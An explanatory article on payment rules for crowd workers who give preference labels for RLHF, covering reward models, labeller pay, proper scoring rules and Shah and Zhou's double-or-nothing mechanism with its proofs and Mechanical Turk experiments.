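# Paying crowd workers for honest preference labels when there are no correct answers

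## What a preference label is and why its honesty is hard to check

A preference label is a worker's report of which of two or more responses from an AI system is better. Companies and researchers use these labels to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The requester is whoever sets the task and pays the workers, usually through an online platform.

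In an ordinary labelling job, such as marking which photographs contain a bicycle, the requester can check a sample of the work. Preference labels often can't be checked this way, because nobody knows the right answer or there isn't one, so the requester can't tell a careless label from a careful one. Economists and computer scientists have proposed payment rules meant to ensure that workers earn the most by judging carefully and honestly.

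### From a choice to a trained model

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how to introduce a new dog to the family cat. The chatbot's language model writes two responses. A worker reads both and picks the better one, and the requester stores the prompt, the two responses and the choice. The requester then uses many thousands of such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score that is higher for responses people are more likely to choose. In further training, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, leaves out the reward model and trains the language model directly on the stored pairs.

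Workers compare replies because nobody can write down a formula for a good one. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Lambert also points out that the chosen response is often only the better of the two. Both may be wrong, so an honest label can still favour a false answer.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write it this way, with *r* for the reward model's score, *x* for the prompt and *y*₁ and *y*₂ for the responses:

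$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If the scores are 2 and 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%, since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ is about 2.72. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same result because only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Training finds the scores that, under this formula, make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 workers choose the first response, the reward model should learn a gap of about 1. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compares the percentages predicted by reward models built at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, with workers' actual choices. The match was very good for a model trained only on helpfulness labels and slightly worse for one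 also trained on labels about harm. A reward model can therefore accurately reproduce the preferences workers report, but it can't correct them. Labels chosen at random shrink the gap it learns, and if workers pick the longer response to save time, it learns to give longer responses higher scores.

### Who labels, and how they get paid

Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of the whole process, so Anthropic's 2022 account is useful even though it is old. Workers held open-ended conversations with a model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. Some workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs that pays per task. Others came from Upwork, a freelancing site where Anthropic could pay by the hour.

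Anthropic kept a group of around 30 "select" workers, split roughly evenly between the two sites. The MTurk half usually produced 80 to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons. Bai and colleagues attributed this to MTurk workers opting in to more work and to a pay structure that encouraged quicker conversations. They found it easier to get very high-quality conversations from people paid by the hour. Bonuses compensated MTurk workers for time lost to technical problems, and no part of the pay depended on the quality of the labels.

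Anthropic chose its workers by spot-checking their writing rather than their labels, on the conjecture that someone who writes well and asks interesting questions will also judge well. When the researchers later compared their own labels with the workers' on about 320 examples, the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers suspected that this sample was unusually poor.

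They had also considered the standard remedy of gold questions, whose correct answers the requester knows and which workers can't tell apart from the rest. These were a poor fit because every conversation was different and the models kept changing. Having workers review one another's choices worked no better, since those who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, and a bonus for agreement would have encouraged them to ask easier questions. A large set of noisy labels can still carry a lot of information, though, and the project produced a useful assistant without sophisticated quality controls.

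Nobody outside the companies knows how much of today's preference data comes from crowds, experts or AI systems. Lambert's textbook says this about the latest models. *Lecture 7*, a set of Lambert's course slides, says that AI feedback has become the default but that the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The slides put the price of one human preference at $1 to $10 or more, and the price of one from an AI system at less than a cent.

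In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on human data, at an estimated $1.30 per example, and on AI-generated data with AI labels, at one to two cents per example. At every budget up to $1,000, the AI data did at least as well. Human data overtook it only at $13,000, and then only on general helpfulness and for two of the three models. Another AI system judged the results, which may have biased them somewhat, though on small samples it agreed with human checkers about as often as the checkers agreed with each other.

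People are still part of the process. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, found the same wording in the technical document for Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model. Stanford CRFM gave Anthropic no credit for disclosing workers' pay because Anthropic does not disclose it.

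Advertised rates are only a rough guide to pay for preference labels because they cover all kinds of AI training work. Experts often write hard problems, while others compare responses. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a September 2026 news report in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, cites figures from the recruiter Mercor of $12 to $25 an hour for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for licensed professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reports offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. It also says experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform. Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* reports a maximum of $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. For preference labels specifically, *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) reports pay of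 about €15 an hour for comparing pieces of code and giving reasons. At six pairs an hour, that is about €2.50 a pair.

Some requesters tie a little of the pay to quality. *MRMR* (2025), a project that hired annotators to build a test for search systems, paid $7 an hour with a quality adjustment of about 10%. Under these arrangements, a worker who does badly may earn nothing, but she does not owe the requester money, and theorists build the same limit into their payment rules. In practice this limit protects workers less than it seems to, since the terms of Outlier, the Scale AI platform in Cook's report, allow it to withhold pay already accrued when it finds a violation. A contractor in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* described a client that sharply cut the time allowed per task and paid nothing for tasks that ran over, a rule that rewards speed even more than piece rates do.

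### Why there may be no correct answer

"No correct answer" covers three situations, and honesty requires something slightly different in each. The signal is the judgement a worker forms after looking carefully, and the report is what she submits. An honest label is a report that matches a signal the worker formed with real effort. Whether a label is honest therefore does not depend on whether it is correct about the responses.

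Sometimes a correct answer exists but the requester doesn't know it. For example, one response may say that two medicines are safe together while the other says they are not. An honest worker investigates as far as the task reasonably allows and reports the response she believes is right, though she may be mistaken. Anthropic told its workers to check facts but did not expect much checking, and the workers often preferred responses with broken web links. The requester could at least pay an expert to settle a sample of these cases.

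In other cases people's values differ. Two careful people can disagree about whether a chatbot asked about assisted dying should lay out the options or steer the person toward a doctor, and an expert's verdict would only add another opinion. The honest label is the worker's verdict by her own values or, if the requester has asked her to apply a written standard, her best reading of that standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn against confusing disagreement over values with a difference in how people read the question. One worker may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, another actionable. Better instructions can resolve these differences in interpretation, which no payment rule will do.

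Then there is taste. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* offers the example of which of two poems is better. Honest here means reporting the one she actually prefers after reading both, and she is the only witness. A survey could show that 70% of readers like the rhyming poem, which would tell the requester nothing about whether this worker is in the 70%. (She may also have no preference at all, and an interface that demands a choice will record one anyway.)

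I would expect the temptations to differ too, but the payment literature mostly treats values and taste alike.

### Four failures

A payment rule might try to prevent any of four problems. The most obvious is too little effort, where the worker skims or doesn't read and so never forms a signal. Liu and colleagues don't assume bad intent, and they mention exhaustion and lack of expertise among the causes, but they expect workers to save effort by labeling at random wherever nobody monitors the work.

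Even a diligent worker may have to guess. She might read two responses that make conflicting medical claims, think each equally likely to be right, and pick one because the form requires it. The requester would rather know that she was unsure. Paying her to work harder does not help if more work would leave her just as unsure, but letting her skip the question might.

The other two failures involve a worker who has a good signal but reports something else. She may report what she expects others to say, because her pay or her standing on the platform depends on agreement. Or she may exaggerate her preferences to steer the model, because she knows the requester will average her labels with other people's. A worker who does this may be very attentive. Liu and colleagues contrast their own careless annotators with those in a model by Hao and Duan (2024), who misstate their preferences to sway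 the requester's aggregate.

### What a flat rate rewards

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes a survey that paid MTurk workers $1.45 for 20 choices between two options, or 7.25 cents a choice. The researchers expected the survey to take 10 minutes, for a wage of $8.70 an hour. It took 26.1 minutes on average, so the actual wage was $3.33 an hour. A worker who clicked every five seconds without reading would finish in 100 seconds and earn at a rate of $52.20 an hour.

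The researchers did include questions with an obvious answer and dropped anyone who got fewer than 7 of 10 right, but a random clicker would pass that check about 17% of the time. Many workers evidently did not rush, or the average time would have been far lower, unless some left the page open while doing something else. Conscience and the hope of further work give workers some reason to answer honestly, but the flat rate does not add to it.

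Paying more per label doesn't help either. Suppose a worker values the time and attention needed to judge a pair carefully at 4 cents. At 7 cents a label, she nets 3 cents by judging carefully and 7 by clicking at random; at 70 cents, she nets 66 or 70. Clicking at random nets her 4 cents more at any rate, because careful and random labels earn the same pay. Hourly pay removes the reward for speed, but a worker can still spend the hour without thinking very hard.

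The requester needs a payment rule that is incentive compatible, meaning that the worker's expected pay is highest when she behaves as the requester wants. Her expected pay is her average pay over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If careful labelling takes effort, the expected gain from a careful, honest label must also exceed the cost of that effort, which is 4 cents in the example.

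### Paying for a forecast, when the truth arrives

Requesters have a well-understood way to pay for honesty if the truth eventually comes out. Suppose one response says that a new bridge will open by 1 March and the other says it won't. The worker reports a probability *q* that it will. On 1 March the requester pays her, in dollars, 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the bridge has opened and 1 − *q*² if it has not. This is a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which a forecaster maximizes her expected pay by reporting the probability she really believes.

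If she believes the bridge has a 70% chance of opening, reporting 0.7 earns her 91 cents if it opens and 51 cents if not, for an expected 0.7 × 91 + 0.3 × 51 = 79 cents. Reporting 1 earns a dollar if it opens and nothing if not, for an expected 70 cents. Reporting 0.5 earns 75 cents either way. In general, if her real belief is *p*, her expected pay changes with her report *q* at the rate 2(*p* − *q*), so it is highest when *q* equals *p*.

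The rule also rewards effort. A worker who does no research and reports 50% can expect 75 cents. If an hour's reading would leave her 90% sure, one way or the other, she can expect 91 cents by doing it. The research raises her expected pay by 16 cents, and the requester can multiply all the payments if that is too little.

Each of these payments depends on what happened on 1 March. No later event will show which of the two poems is better, so the requester has to put something else in the formula or give up on it. If she uses her own opinion, workers have reason to predict that opinion, and if she uses another worker's report, they have reason to predict that report. Suppose the rule pays 10 cents for matching another worker's report, and a worker who prefers the unrhymed poem thinks there is a 70% chance that the other worker chose the rhyming one. Her expected payment is 3 cents if she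 reports her real preference and 7 cents if she reports the rhyming poem instead.

Pay that depends on other people's reports also makes labelling a game in the economist's sense, because each worker's best choice depends on what the others do. The standard way to analyse a game is to look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no worker can gain by changing only their own. Under the matching rule, honest labelling can be an equilibrium if each worker's own judgement is a good enough guide to the other's. But it is also an equilibrium for both workers to always choose the response on the left without reading either response, since they then match every time and collect the full 10 cents.

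## Skip options and the no-free-lunch rule when some answers are known

A worker's pay need not depend on other people's reports if the requester knows the right answer to a few of the questions. These gold questions might be comparisons in which one response gets a sum wrong, or gives a date that the requester has looked up. The simplest scheme pays a fixed amount for each gold question the worker gets right. This rewards her for reading, but a worker who has read both responses carefully and still doesn't know the answer can also gain by guessing, because she loses nothing if she is wrong.

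*Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) describes a payment rule under which a worker who doesn't know an answer can expect to earn more by saying so than by guessing. The rule is for objective questions, such as whether a photograph shows the Golden Gate Bridge, so it covers only the comparisons that have a right answer.

### Double or nothing

A task has *N* questions, and *G* of them are gold. The requester places the gold questions at random among the rest. The worker can answer each question or skip it by marking "I'm not sure". Her confidence in a question is the probability she assigns to her best answer being right. The requester chooses a threshold *T* and wants her to answer when her confidence is above *T* and skip when it is below.

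The requester then looks only at the gold questions. The worker's bonus starts at a fixed amount. Each correct gold answer multiplies it by 1/*T*, a skip leaves it alone, and an error multiplies it by zero. If μ is the largest possible bonus and *C* the number of correct gold answers, she gets

$$\text{bonus} = \begin{cases} \mu\,T^{\,G-C} & \text{if none of her gold answers is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if any of them is wrong} \end{cases}$$

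A requester who owes every worker some minimum payment adds it on top.

In Shah and Zhou's example, *T* is 1/2, there are three gold questions, and the bonus starts at 10 cents. It doubles with each correct gold answer, to 20, 40 and then 80 cents, and a single error reduces it to zero. They compare this with an additive rule that has the same 80-cent maximum and pays 26.7 cents for each correct gold answer, 13.3 for each skip and nothing for an error. The additive rule is also incentive compatible, because a worker with confidence *p* expects 26.7 × *p* cents from answering, which is more than 13.3 exactly when *p* is above 1/2.

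The two rules differ in what bad workers earn. Suppose each question has two options and a worker picks at random. She has a one in eight chance of getting all three gold questions right, so she earns an average of 10 cents under double or nothing and 40 cents under the additive rule. A worker who skips every question earns exactly those amounts.

This rule lowers a good worker's average bonus and makes her more likely to get nothing. If she is 90% sure of every answer, all three gold answers are right with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, so she expects about 58 cents and has a 27% chance of getting no bonus. Under the additive rule, she would expect 72 cents and have a 0.1% chance of getting no bonus.

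With two options, a threshold of 1/2 also makes the skip button nearly useless, because a worker must think the response she favours is at least 50% likely to be right, so she never gains by skipping. (This is why the guesser and the skipper both expect 10 cents.) To get skips on two-way comparisons, the requester has to set *T* higher, which raises the payment for skipping everything. With three gold questions and an 80-cent maximum, skipping them all pays 24 cents at *T* = 2/3 and 58 cents at *T* = 0.9, while random guessing still pays 10 cents on average.

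### Why honesty about confidence pays best

In any set of *G* questions that might be the gold ones, each question the worker answers with confidence *p* multiplies her bonus by 1/*T* if she is right, which has probability *p*, and by zero if she is wrong. The average multiplier is therefore *p*/*T*. Each question she skips multiplies the bonus by 1. Shah and Zhou assume that her chances of being right on different questions are independent, so her expected bonus is the starting amount times the product of these average multipliers.

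The ratio *p*/*T* is greater than 1 when *p* is above *T* and less than 1 when *p* is below it. None of the factors is negative, so she maximizes the product by maximizing each factor. She should skip when *p* is below *T*. When *p* is above *T*, she should give the answer she thinks most likely, since *p*/*T* grows with *p*. These choices are best whichever questions are gold, so she doesn't need to be able to identify them.

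Suppose the three gold questions have several options each and she is 90%, 70% and 40% sure of her best answers. With *T* = 1/2 and a 10-cent start, answering the first two and skipping the last earns her 10 × 1.8 × 1.4, or about 25 cents, on average. Answering the last one too would multiply that by 0.8, reducing it to about 20 cents.

The incentive to skip when unsure depends on the independence assumption. Suppose a worker is 60% sure she has understood the instructions. If she has, all her answers will be right, and if she hasn't, they will all be wrong. With *T* = 2/3 the requester wants her to skip, because she is only 60% confident in each answer. But a bonus that starts at 10 cents grows to almost 34 after three correct answers. If she answers everything, she expects 60% of that, about 20 cents, which is twice what she gets by skipping everything. Doubts like hers are common in preference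 labelling, where a worker may be unsure what the requester means by "better", and such a doubt affects every question in the batch.

The proof also assumes that the worker knows how confident she is. A worker who believes she is right 90% of the time but is right only 70% of the time expects to earn 58 cents a task and averages 27. She might learn from the shortfall, but she'd need many tasks to tell it from bad luck. Shah and Zhou call exact knowledge of one's own confidence an idealization, which is one reason they let workers skip or report a rough confidence level instead of asking for a percentage.

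### Why no other rule will do

Shah and Zhou proved that no payment rule gentler than taking away the whole bonus for one mistake can both keep guessers from earning much and satisfy what they call the no-free-lunch axiom. The axiom requires that a worker who attempts some gold questions and gets them all wrong receives the minimum payment, which is zero in the examples here.

They describe the requirement as extremely mild, since even a random guesser will usually get something right. But it also covers a careful worker who skips nine gold questions and answers the tenth wrong, so it is stricter than it sounds. The additive rule violates it because, with three gold questions, it still pays 26.7 cents for one error and two skips.

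The proof starts from a fact about every incentive-compatible payment. Pick one gold question, hold fixed how the worker did on the others, and write *f*(right), *f*(wrong) and *f*(skip) for what she gets in each case. Then

$$T\,f(\text{right}) + (1-T)\,f(\text{wrong}) = f(\text{skip})$$

To see why, let *q* be her confidence that her answer is right. Answering is worth *q* *f*(right) + (1 − *q*) *f*(wrong), a straight line in *q*. This line has to lie below *f*(skip) when *q* is less than *T* and above it when *q* is greater, so the two must be equal at *T*.

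The worker doesn't know how she did on the other questions, so this argument shows only that the two sides are equal on average over her possible results. But the averages must be equal for every combination of confidences she might have in the questions she attempted, and the difference between them is a polynomial in those confidences. A polynomial that is zero throughout a region has only zero coefficients, so the identity holds for each set of results separately. If only some questions are gold, a further induction gives the same identity.

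The next step is to show that any error reduces the payment to zero. Under the no-free-lunch rule, a worker with at least one error and no correct answers gets nothing. Now suppose she has at least one error and exactly one correct answer. If she had got that question wrong or skipped it, she would have had at least one error and no correct answers, so she would have been paid nothing. So *f*(wrong) and *f*(skip) are both zero, and the identity reduces to *T* *f*(right) = 0, which means she is also paid nothing when she gets the question right. The same reasoning extends to workers with an error and two correct answers, then three, and so on up to *G* − 1.

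The remaining case is a worker with no errors. Since *f*(wrong) is now zero, the identity reduces to *f*(right) = *f*(skip)/*T*. If we start from the payment for skipping every gold question and change the skips to correct answers one at a time, each change multiplies the payment by 1/*T*. This is the double-or-nothing rule. The requester can choose only *T* and the size of the bonus.

A requester who wants to penalize a single mistake less harshly therefore has to give up the no-free-lunch rule, as in the additive scheme, and pay guessers more.

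### What it costs to deter spammers

Shah and Zhou also compared double or nothing with all incentive-compatible payments with the same maximum, including those that break the no-free-lunch rule. Double or nothing pays strictly the least to a worker who skips any given number of gold questions and guesses the rest at random. It also pays the least to a worker who gets more than a given fraction of her attempted gold questions wrong, whatever fraction the requester chooses.

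In the numerical example, any rule that pays 80 cents for three correct answers must pay a random guesser at least 10 cents on average, because she gets all three right one time in eight and no payment can be negative. A worker who skips everything must also get at least 10 cents. Since *f*(wrong) is at least zero, the identity implies that *f*(skip) is at least *T* times *f*(right), so replacing the three correct answers with skips one at a time can't bring the pay below 40, then 20, then 10 cents.

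Adding gold questions quickly shrinks these payments. With ten of them and *T* = 1/2, the guesser and the skipper each expect less than a tenth of a cent, while the additive rule still gives them 40 cents. Honest workers also earn less. The worker who is 90% sure of everything now gets all ten gold questions right only 35% of the time, so her expected bonus falls from 58 cents to 28. The variance in her pay rises, because the maximum is still 80 cents and she is less likely to earn it, although Shah and Zhou suggest that more gold questions reduce the variance.

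### Why skipping everything must pay something

Paying ten cents to a worker who skips every gold question still looks like a free lunch. Shah and Zhou consider a stricter axiom, strong no-free-lunch, which would give the minimum payment to anyone with no correct gold answers, including those who skip them all. This adds only one case to the original rule, but no incentive-compatible payment scheme can satisfy it.

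The requester wants a worker whose confidence is below *T* on every question to skip them all, but under the stricter axiom she would then get nothing. The rule must pay something for some set of results, or nobody would have a reason to work. If she has any chance of achieving those results, her expected pay from attempting the necessary questions is above zero, so she guesses instead of skipping.

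Even if the requester ignores such workers and considers only people who are confident about at least one question, no rule works unless every question is gold. Suppose a worker gets question 1 wrong. By the same kind of argument as before, her expected pay for then getting question 2 right must be zero, so she must earn nothing in every case. In one of those cases, question 2 is gold and question 1 is not, and the requester sees one correct answer and no errors. A single correct answer must therefore pay nothing, and a worker who is sure of only one question has no reason to answer it. If every question is gold, a suitable rule exists, but then the requester already has all the answers and doesn't need to buy labels.

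So the requester must pay workers something for skipping if they are to skip honestly. At *T* = 2/3, this payment is 30% of the maximum bonus with three gold questions, and the requester needs twelve gold questions to get it below 1%.

### Levels of confidence and fear of losing

A skip button divides confidence into only two ranges. Shah and Zhou extended the scheme to several levels, again multiplying the bonus once for each gold question. In their bridge task, marking an answer "absolutely sure" multiplied the bonus by 1.5 if the answer was right and by zero if it was wrong. "Moderately sure" multiplied it by 1.4 or 0.5, and "I don't know" left it unchanged.

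A worker who is 70% sure multiplies her bonus by an average of 1.05 if she says "absolutely sure", 1.13 if she says "moderately sure", and 1 if she skips, so the honest middle answer is best for her. At 95% confidence, "absolutely sure" is best, with an average of about 1.43 compared with 1.36 for "moderately sure". Setting the averages equal shows that she does best to skip below about 56% confidence, say "moderately sure" from there to 83%, and say "absolutely sure" above that.

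For any number of confidence levels, the requester decides how confident a worker should be to choose each level over skipping, and how confident to choose it over the level below. These thresholds determine the multipliers. Again, only one incentive-compatible rule satisfies a generalized no-free-lunch axiom, which requires the minimum payment when a worker attempts some gold questions, marks every answer with the highest confidence and gets them all wrong. Even if every question is gold, no incentive-compatible rule can satisfy the strong version, under which anyone with no correct answers gets no pay.

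All of this assumes that workers care only about their average pay. But many people would rather have a certain 40 cents than a 50% chance of 80 cents. Economists describe such preferences with a utility function, which gives the value of each amount of money to a person. Suppose a worker's utility is the square root of her bonus. Doubling the bonus then multiplies her utility by only 1.41, so under the ordinary rule with *T* = 1/2 she skips any question she is less than 71% sure of, including some whose answers would have been useful to the requester.

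Shah and Zhou fix this by applying the multipliers to utility and paying whatever amount of money produces that utility. For the square-root worker, the bonus would start at 1.25 cents and quadruple with each correct answer, to 5, 20 and 80 cents. This is again the only rule that works, but the requester has to know the worker's utility function, which will vary widely in a crowd of strangers.

They think the ordinary rule will usually be good enough, because tasks last minutes and pay cents, and workers do tens or hundreds a day, so the luck averages out. This is true for someone who does many similar tasks. Over a hundred tasks like the 80-cent example, the worker who is 90% sure of everything expects about $58 and will usually end up within $7 of it. But someone who tries one task and gets nothing may not come back to do more.

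### The Mechanical Turk experiments

Shah and Zhou tested the payments on Amazon Mechanical Turk between June and October 2013. They set nine tasks, five with multiple-choice questions and four in which workers typed out text or speech. They ran each task under three schemes: a baseline with no skip button that paid a fixed amount per correct gold answer, the skip scheme, and a scheme with two levels of confidence. Each scheme had 35 workers per task, for a total of 945 worker-tasks. Workers needed a record of at least 100 completed tasks and 95% approval. Everyone got a fixed payment of 2 to 5 cents on top of any bonus. The bonuses in the baseline and the skip scheme were as follows.

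| Task | Questions (gold) | Baseline bonus per correct gold answer | Skip scheme: start and multiplier | Largest bonus, baseline / skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the Golden Gate Bridge? | 21 (3) | 5¢ | 5.9¢, × 1.5 | 15¢ / 20¢ |
| Type out license plates | 18 (4) | 10¢ | 0.62¢, × 3 | 40¢ / 50¢ |
| Name the dog breed | 85 (7) | 8¢ | 0.78¢, × 2 | 56¢ / 100¢ |
| Identify heads of countries | 20 (4) | 2.5¢ | 0.25¢, × 3 | 10¢ / 20¢ |
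| Match flags to continents | 126 (8) | 4¢ | 0.2¢, × 2 | 32¢ / 51¢ |
| Distinguish textures | 24 (4) | 10¢ | 3.1¢, × 2 | 40¢ / 50¢ |
| Type out a blurry film certificate | 11 (2) | 20¢ | 5.5¢, × 3 | 40¢ / 50¢ |
| Type out a blurry page of Shakespeare | 12 (2) | 20¢ | 5.5¢, × 3 | 40¢ / 50¢ |
| Type out audio clips | 10 (2) | 20¢ | 5.5¢, × 3 | 40¢ / 50¢ |

In the bridge task, workers got 7% of attempted answers wrong under the skip scheme, compared with 23% under the baseline, for almost the same average payment. Across the nine tasks, both new schemes had much lower error rates among attempted answers than the baseline. Total spending was similar, and slightly lower in most tasks. In the scheme with confidence levels, workers were right more often when they marked themselves as surer.

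A skip option can lower the error rate among attempted answers without making workers judge more carefully. Suppose a worker faces 100 two-option questions, knows the answers to 54, and guesses the other 46. She will get about 23 wrong. If she can skip and does so whenever she would have guessed, her error rate falls to zero, though she knows no more than before. The requester then gets 54 correct labels instead of 100 labels with about 23 errors.

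Shah and Zhou therefore also compared errors after combining several workers' labels. For the five multiple-choice tasks, they repeatedly drew 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 workers at random and took a majority vote on each question. In most cases the skip scheme still had fewer errors, and in many it had at most half as many. This is better evidence because it includes any errors caused by having fewer votes when workers skip.

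This comparison still doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment formula, because the skip scheme also differed from the baseline in other ways. It had a skip button, its instructions told workers to skip when unsure, and its largest bonus was 1.25 to 2 times as high. There was no scheme with the same button and additive pay, which would have separated these effects.

Shah and Zhou present the experiments as preliminary. Workers saw each rule for only a few tasks and a small amount of money, too little to expect them to understand it fully, and Shah and Zhou would not expect moderate changes in the amounts to alter the results much. They argue that incentive compatibility matters later, when a platform has used a rule long enough for people to look for ways to game it. That is reasonable, but if the exact amounts made little difference, the fall in errors is weak evidence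 for the exact formula, because workers may simply have noticed that a mistake could cost them the whole bonus.

### Approving several answers, and a second look

A worker who skips a question often knows something about the answer that the requester never learns. She might be sure that an animal in a photograph is either a cheetah or a leopard, but not know which. Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015), in *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, let workers select every option that could be right. If one worker selects "cheetah" and "leopard" and another selects "cheetah" and "jaguar", the requester can infer that the animal is probably a cheetah.

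No payment can get workers to select exactly the options they think have any chance of being right, however small. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a worker either rules an option out or gives it a probability above some known number ρ. The bonus starts at its maximum and shrinks by the fraction ρ for each incorrect option she selects, and it falls to zero if she leaves out the right answer to any gold question.

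Say there is one gold question with four options, ρ is 20% and the maximum payment is 80 cents. A worker who is 60% sure of cheetah and 40% sure of leopard gets 64 cents for certain by selecting both. Selecting only cheetah gives her an expected 48 cents, and selecting all four pays 41 cents. A worker with finer beliefs will add options in order of likelihood as long as each new one accounts for more than 20% of the total probability she has selected. This payment is again the only one that works under a version of the no-free-lunch rule adapted to this format.

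The extra options make no difference to an ordinary preference label. When there are only two responses, selecting both is the same as skipping, and the formula becomes double or nothing with *T* equal to 1 − ρ. The format could help when workers pick the best of four or more responses, provided one of them is right.

Shah and colleagues tested approval voting on Mechanical Turk with three tasks (languages, animals and textures) and more than 200 workers in each. They randomly assigned workers to one of four schemes, including the original rule, double or nothing with a skip button, which was therefore tested a second time. Workers selected two or three options in over 40% of responses, which suggests that they understood the format.

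Two of the schemes differed only in pay. Both used the same approval-voting screen, but one paid a fixed bonus and the other paid by the new formula. Taken together, the number of options selected and the share of correct responses differed between them in all three tasks (*p* < 0.01). Unlike the earlier experiments, this comparison isolates the effect of pay. But the test treats responses as independent even though each worker gave many, so the evidence is weaker than the *p*-values suggest. Shah and colleagues wrote that several groups should ideally run experiments on such schemes, but no other group appears to have published a replication of the double-or-nothing experiments.

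Neither skipping nor approval voting helps with slips, where a worker knows the answer but clicks the wrong button. To correct slips, *No Oops, You Won't Do It Again* (Shah and Zhou, 2016) proposes two stages. The worker answers, then sees a reference answer, which may itself be wrong, and can change her answer. According to an ICML reviewer of the paper, the reference can come from other workers or from an answer key. A worker could click anything in the first stage and copy the reference in the second, but Shah and Zhou prove that under their payment rule she does best by answering honestly in both. They also report large gains in numerical experiments that trained machine-learning systems on the corrected labels.

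*An Empirical Study on Short- and Long-Term Effects of Self-Correction* (Kobayashi, Morita and colleagues, 2018) examined how the second look affects real workers, both immediately and on later tasks. The second look helped more when the reference answers came from better workers. Some workers also got better at the task, but not at similar ones.

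## Skips, ties and "not sure" when there is no answer key

Nobody can write gold questions for a pair of poems. The requester could still keep the double-or-nothing formula by having another person judge a few of the pairs in the batch and counting a worker's answer as right if it matches that person's choice.

Her confidence of being right then becomes her chance of matching the reference, which may have little to do with which poem she likes.

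### Paying for a match

Suppose the reference is the honest choice of one other worker, drawn at random for each pair, and our worker knows how opinion divides. Her bonus changes by these average multipliers (the chance of a match divided by *T*):

| Split of opinion and threshold | Report the majority's choice | Report the minority's choice | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45, *T* = 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1 |
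| 70 to 30, *T* = 0.6 | 1.17 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 70 to 30, *T* = 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 1 |

Every worker who knows the split on the 55-to-45 pair does best to skip it, whichever response she prefers. The pair then drops out of the data, and the requester loses the comparisons that would have shown where people disagree.

On the 70-to-30 pair, a worker in the minority earns most by reporting the majority's choice. With three such pairs checked and an 80-cent maximum, she can expect 27 cents from doing this, 17 from skipping all three, 10 from clicking at random and only 2 from answering honestly. Raising *T* to 0.75 makes her skip instead of giving a false label, but the majority then skips too, so the requester learns nothing about the pair.

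If the reference is a panel's majority vote, the result depends on the panel's size. On the 55-to-45 pair, the majority of a five-judge panel matches the larger group's choice about 59% of the time, so workers skip at *T* = 0.6. With seven judges it matches about 61% of the time, so everyone who knows the split reports the larger group's choice. On the 70-to-30 pair, a seven-judge majority matches 87% of the time, so the minority no longer skips even at *T* = 0.75.

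It helps that workers often don't know the split. Suppose a worker starts out thinking every split is equally likely. Her own preference is then her only evidence about other people's, and it raises the chance she gives to another worker sharing it to two in three. She therefore answers honestly if *T* = 0.6 but skips if *T* = 0.75. The scheme is safest with workers who have no idea what others think, but workers learn more about that with every batch.

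Changing the formula doesn't solve this problem if pay still depends only on a worker's report and the reference. Suppose two workers prefer different poems but agree about what the reference is likely to be. For any given report, both would expect the same pay, so honesty can't pay strictly more than lying for both of them.

Most of Shah and Zhou's algebra still holds after the change. Their proof requires an event whose probability the worker can estimate but can't influence, and a choice that someone else has already made qualifies. Double or nothing is still the only incentive-compatible payment that satisfies the no-free-lunch rule. But "incentive compatible" now means that the worker reports the option she thinks is most likely to match the reference, and skips when she is too unsure of the match. *T* is now a threshold for predicted agreement, not accuracy. The no-free-lunch rule also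 loses its justification, because a worker who disagrees with the reference every time may be the most careful person in the batch and have unusual taste.

Two of the proof's assumptions also get harder to defend. The first is that questions are independent. A worker who dislikes long answers will tend to match the crowd on many pairs or miss on many, depending on whether the crowd dislikes them too. The second is that each worker can be analysed alone, which Shah and Zhou assume because gold answers don't depend on what anyone else does. That still works if the reference judges are a separate panel on fixed pay. If workers check one another, they can again all match by always clicking on the left answer.

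### What a skip can mean

A skip on a preference question can mean several things, while a skip on a question with an answer key means roughly that the worker doesn't know. A requester who trains on preference labels should handle each meaning differently.

The worker may be indifferent, meaning she read both responses and likes them equally. This is information about the pair, and the reward model should learn a reward gap near zero.

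A worker may be unable to judge a pair, for example because one response recommends a drug she has never heard of. The two responses could still differ greatly in quality, so recording a tie could teach the model something false. The requester should leave her answer out of training and send the pair to someone who knows the subject.

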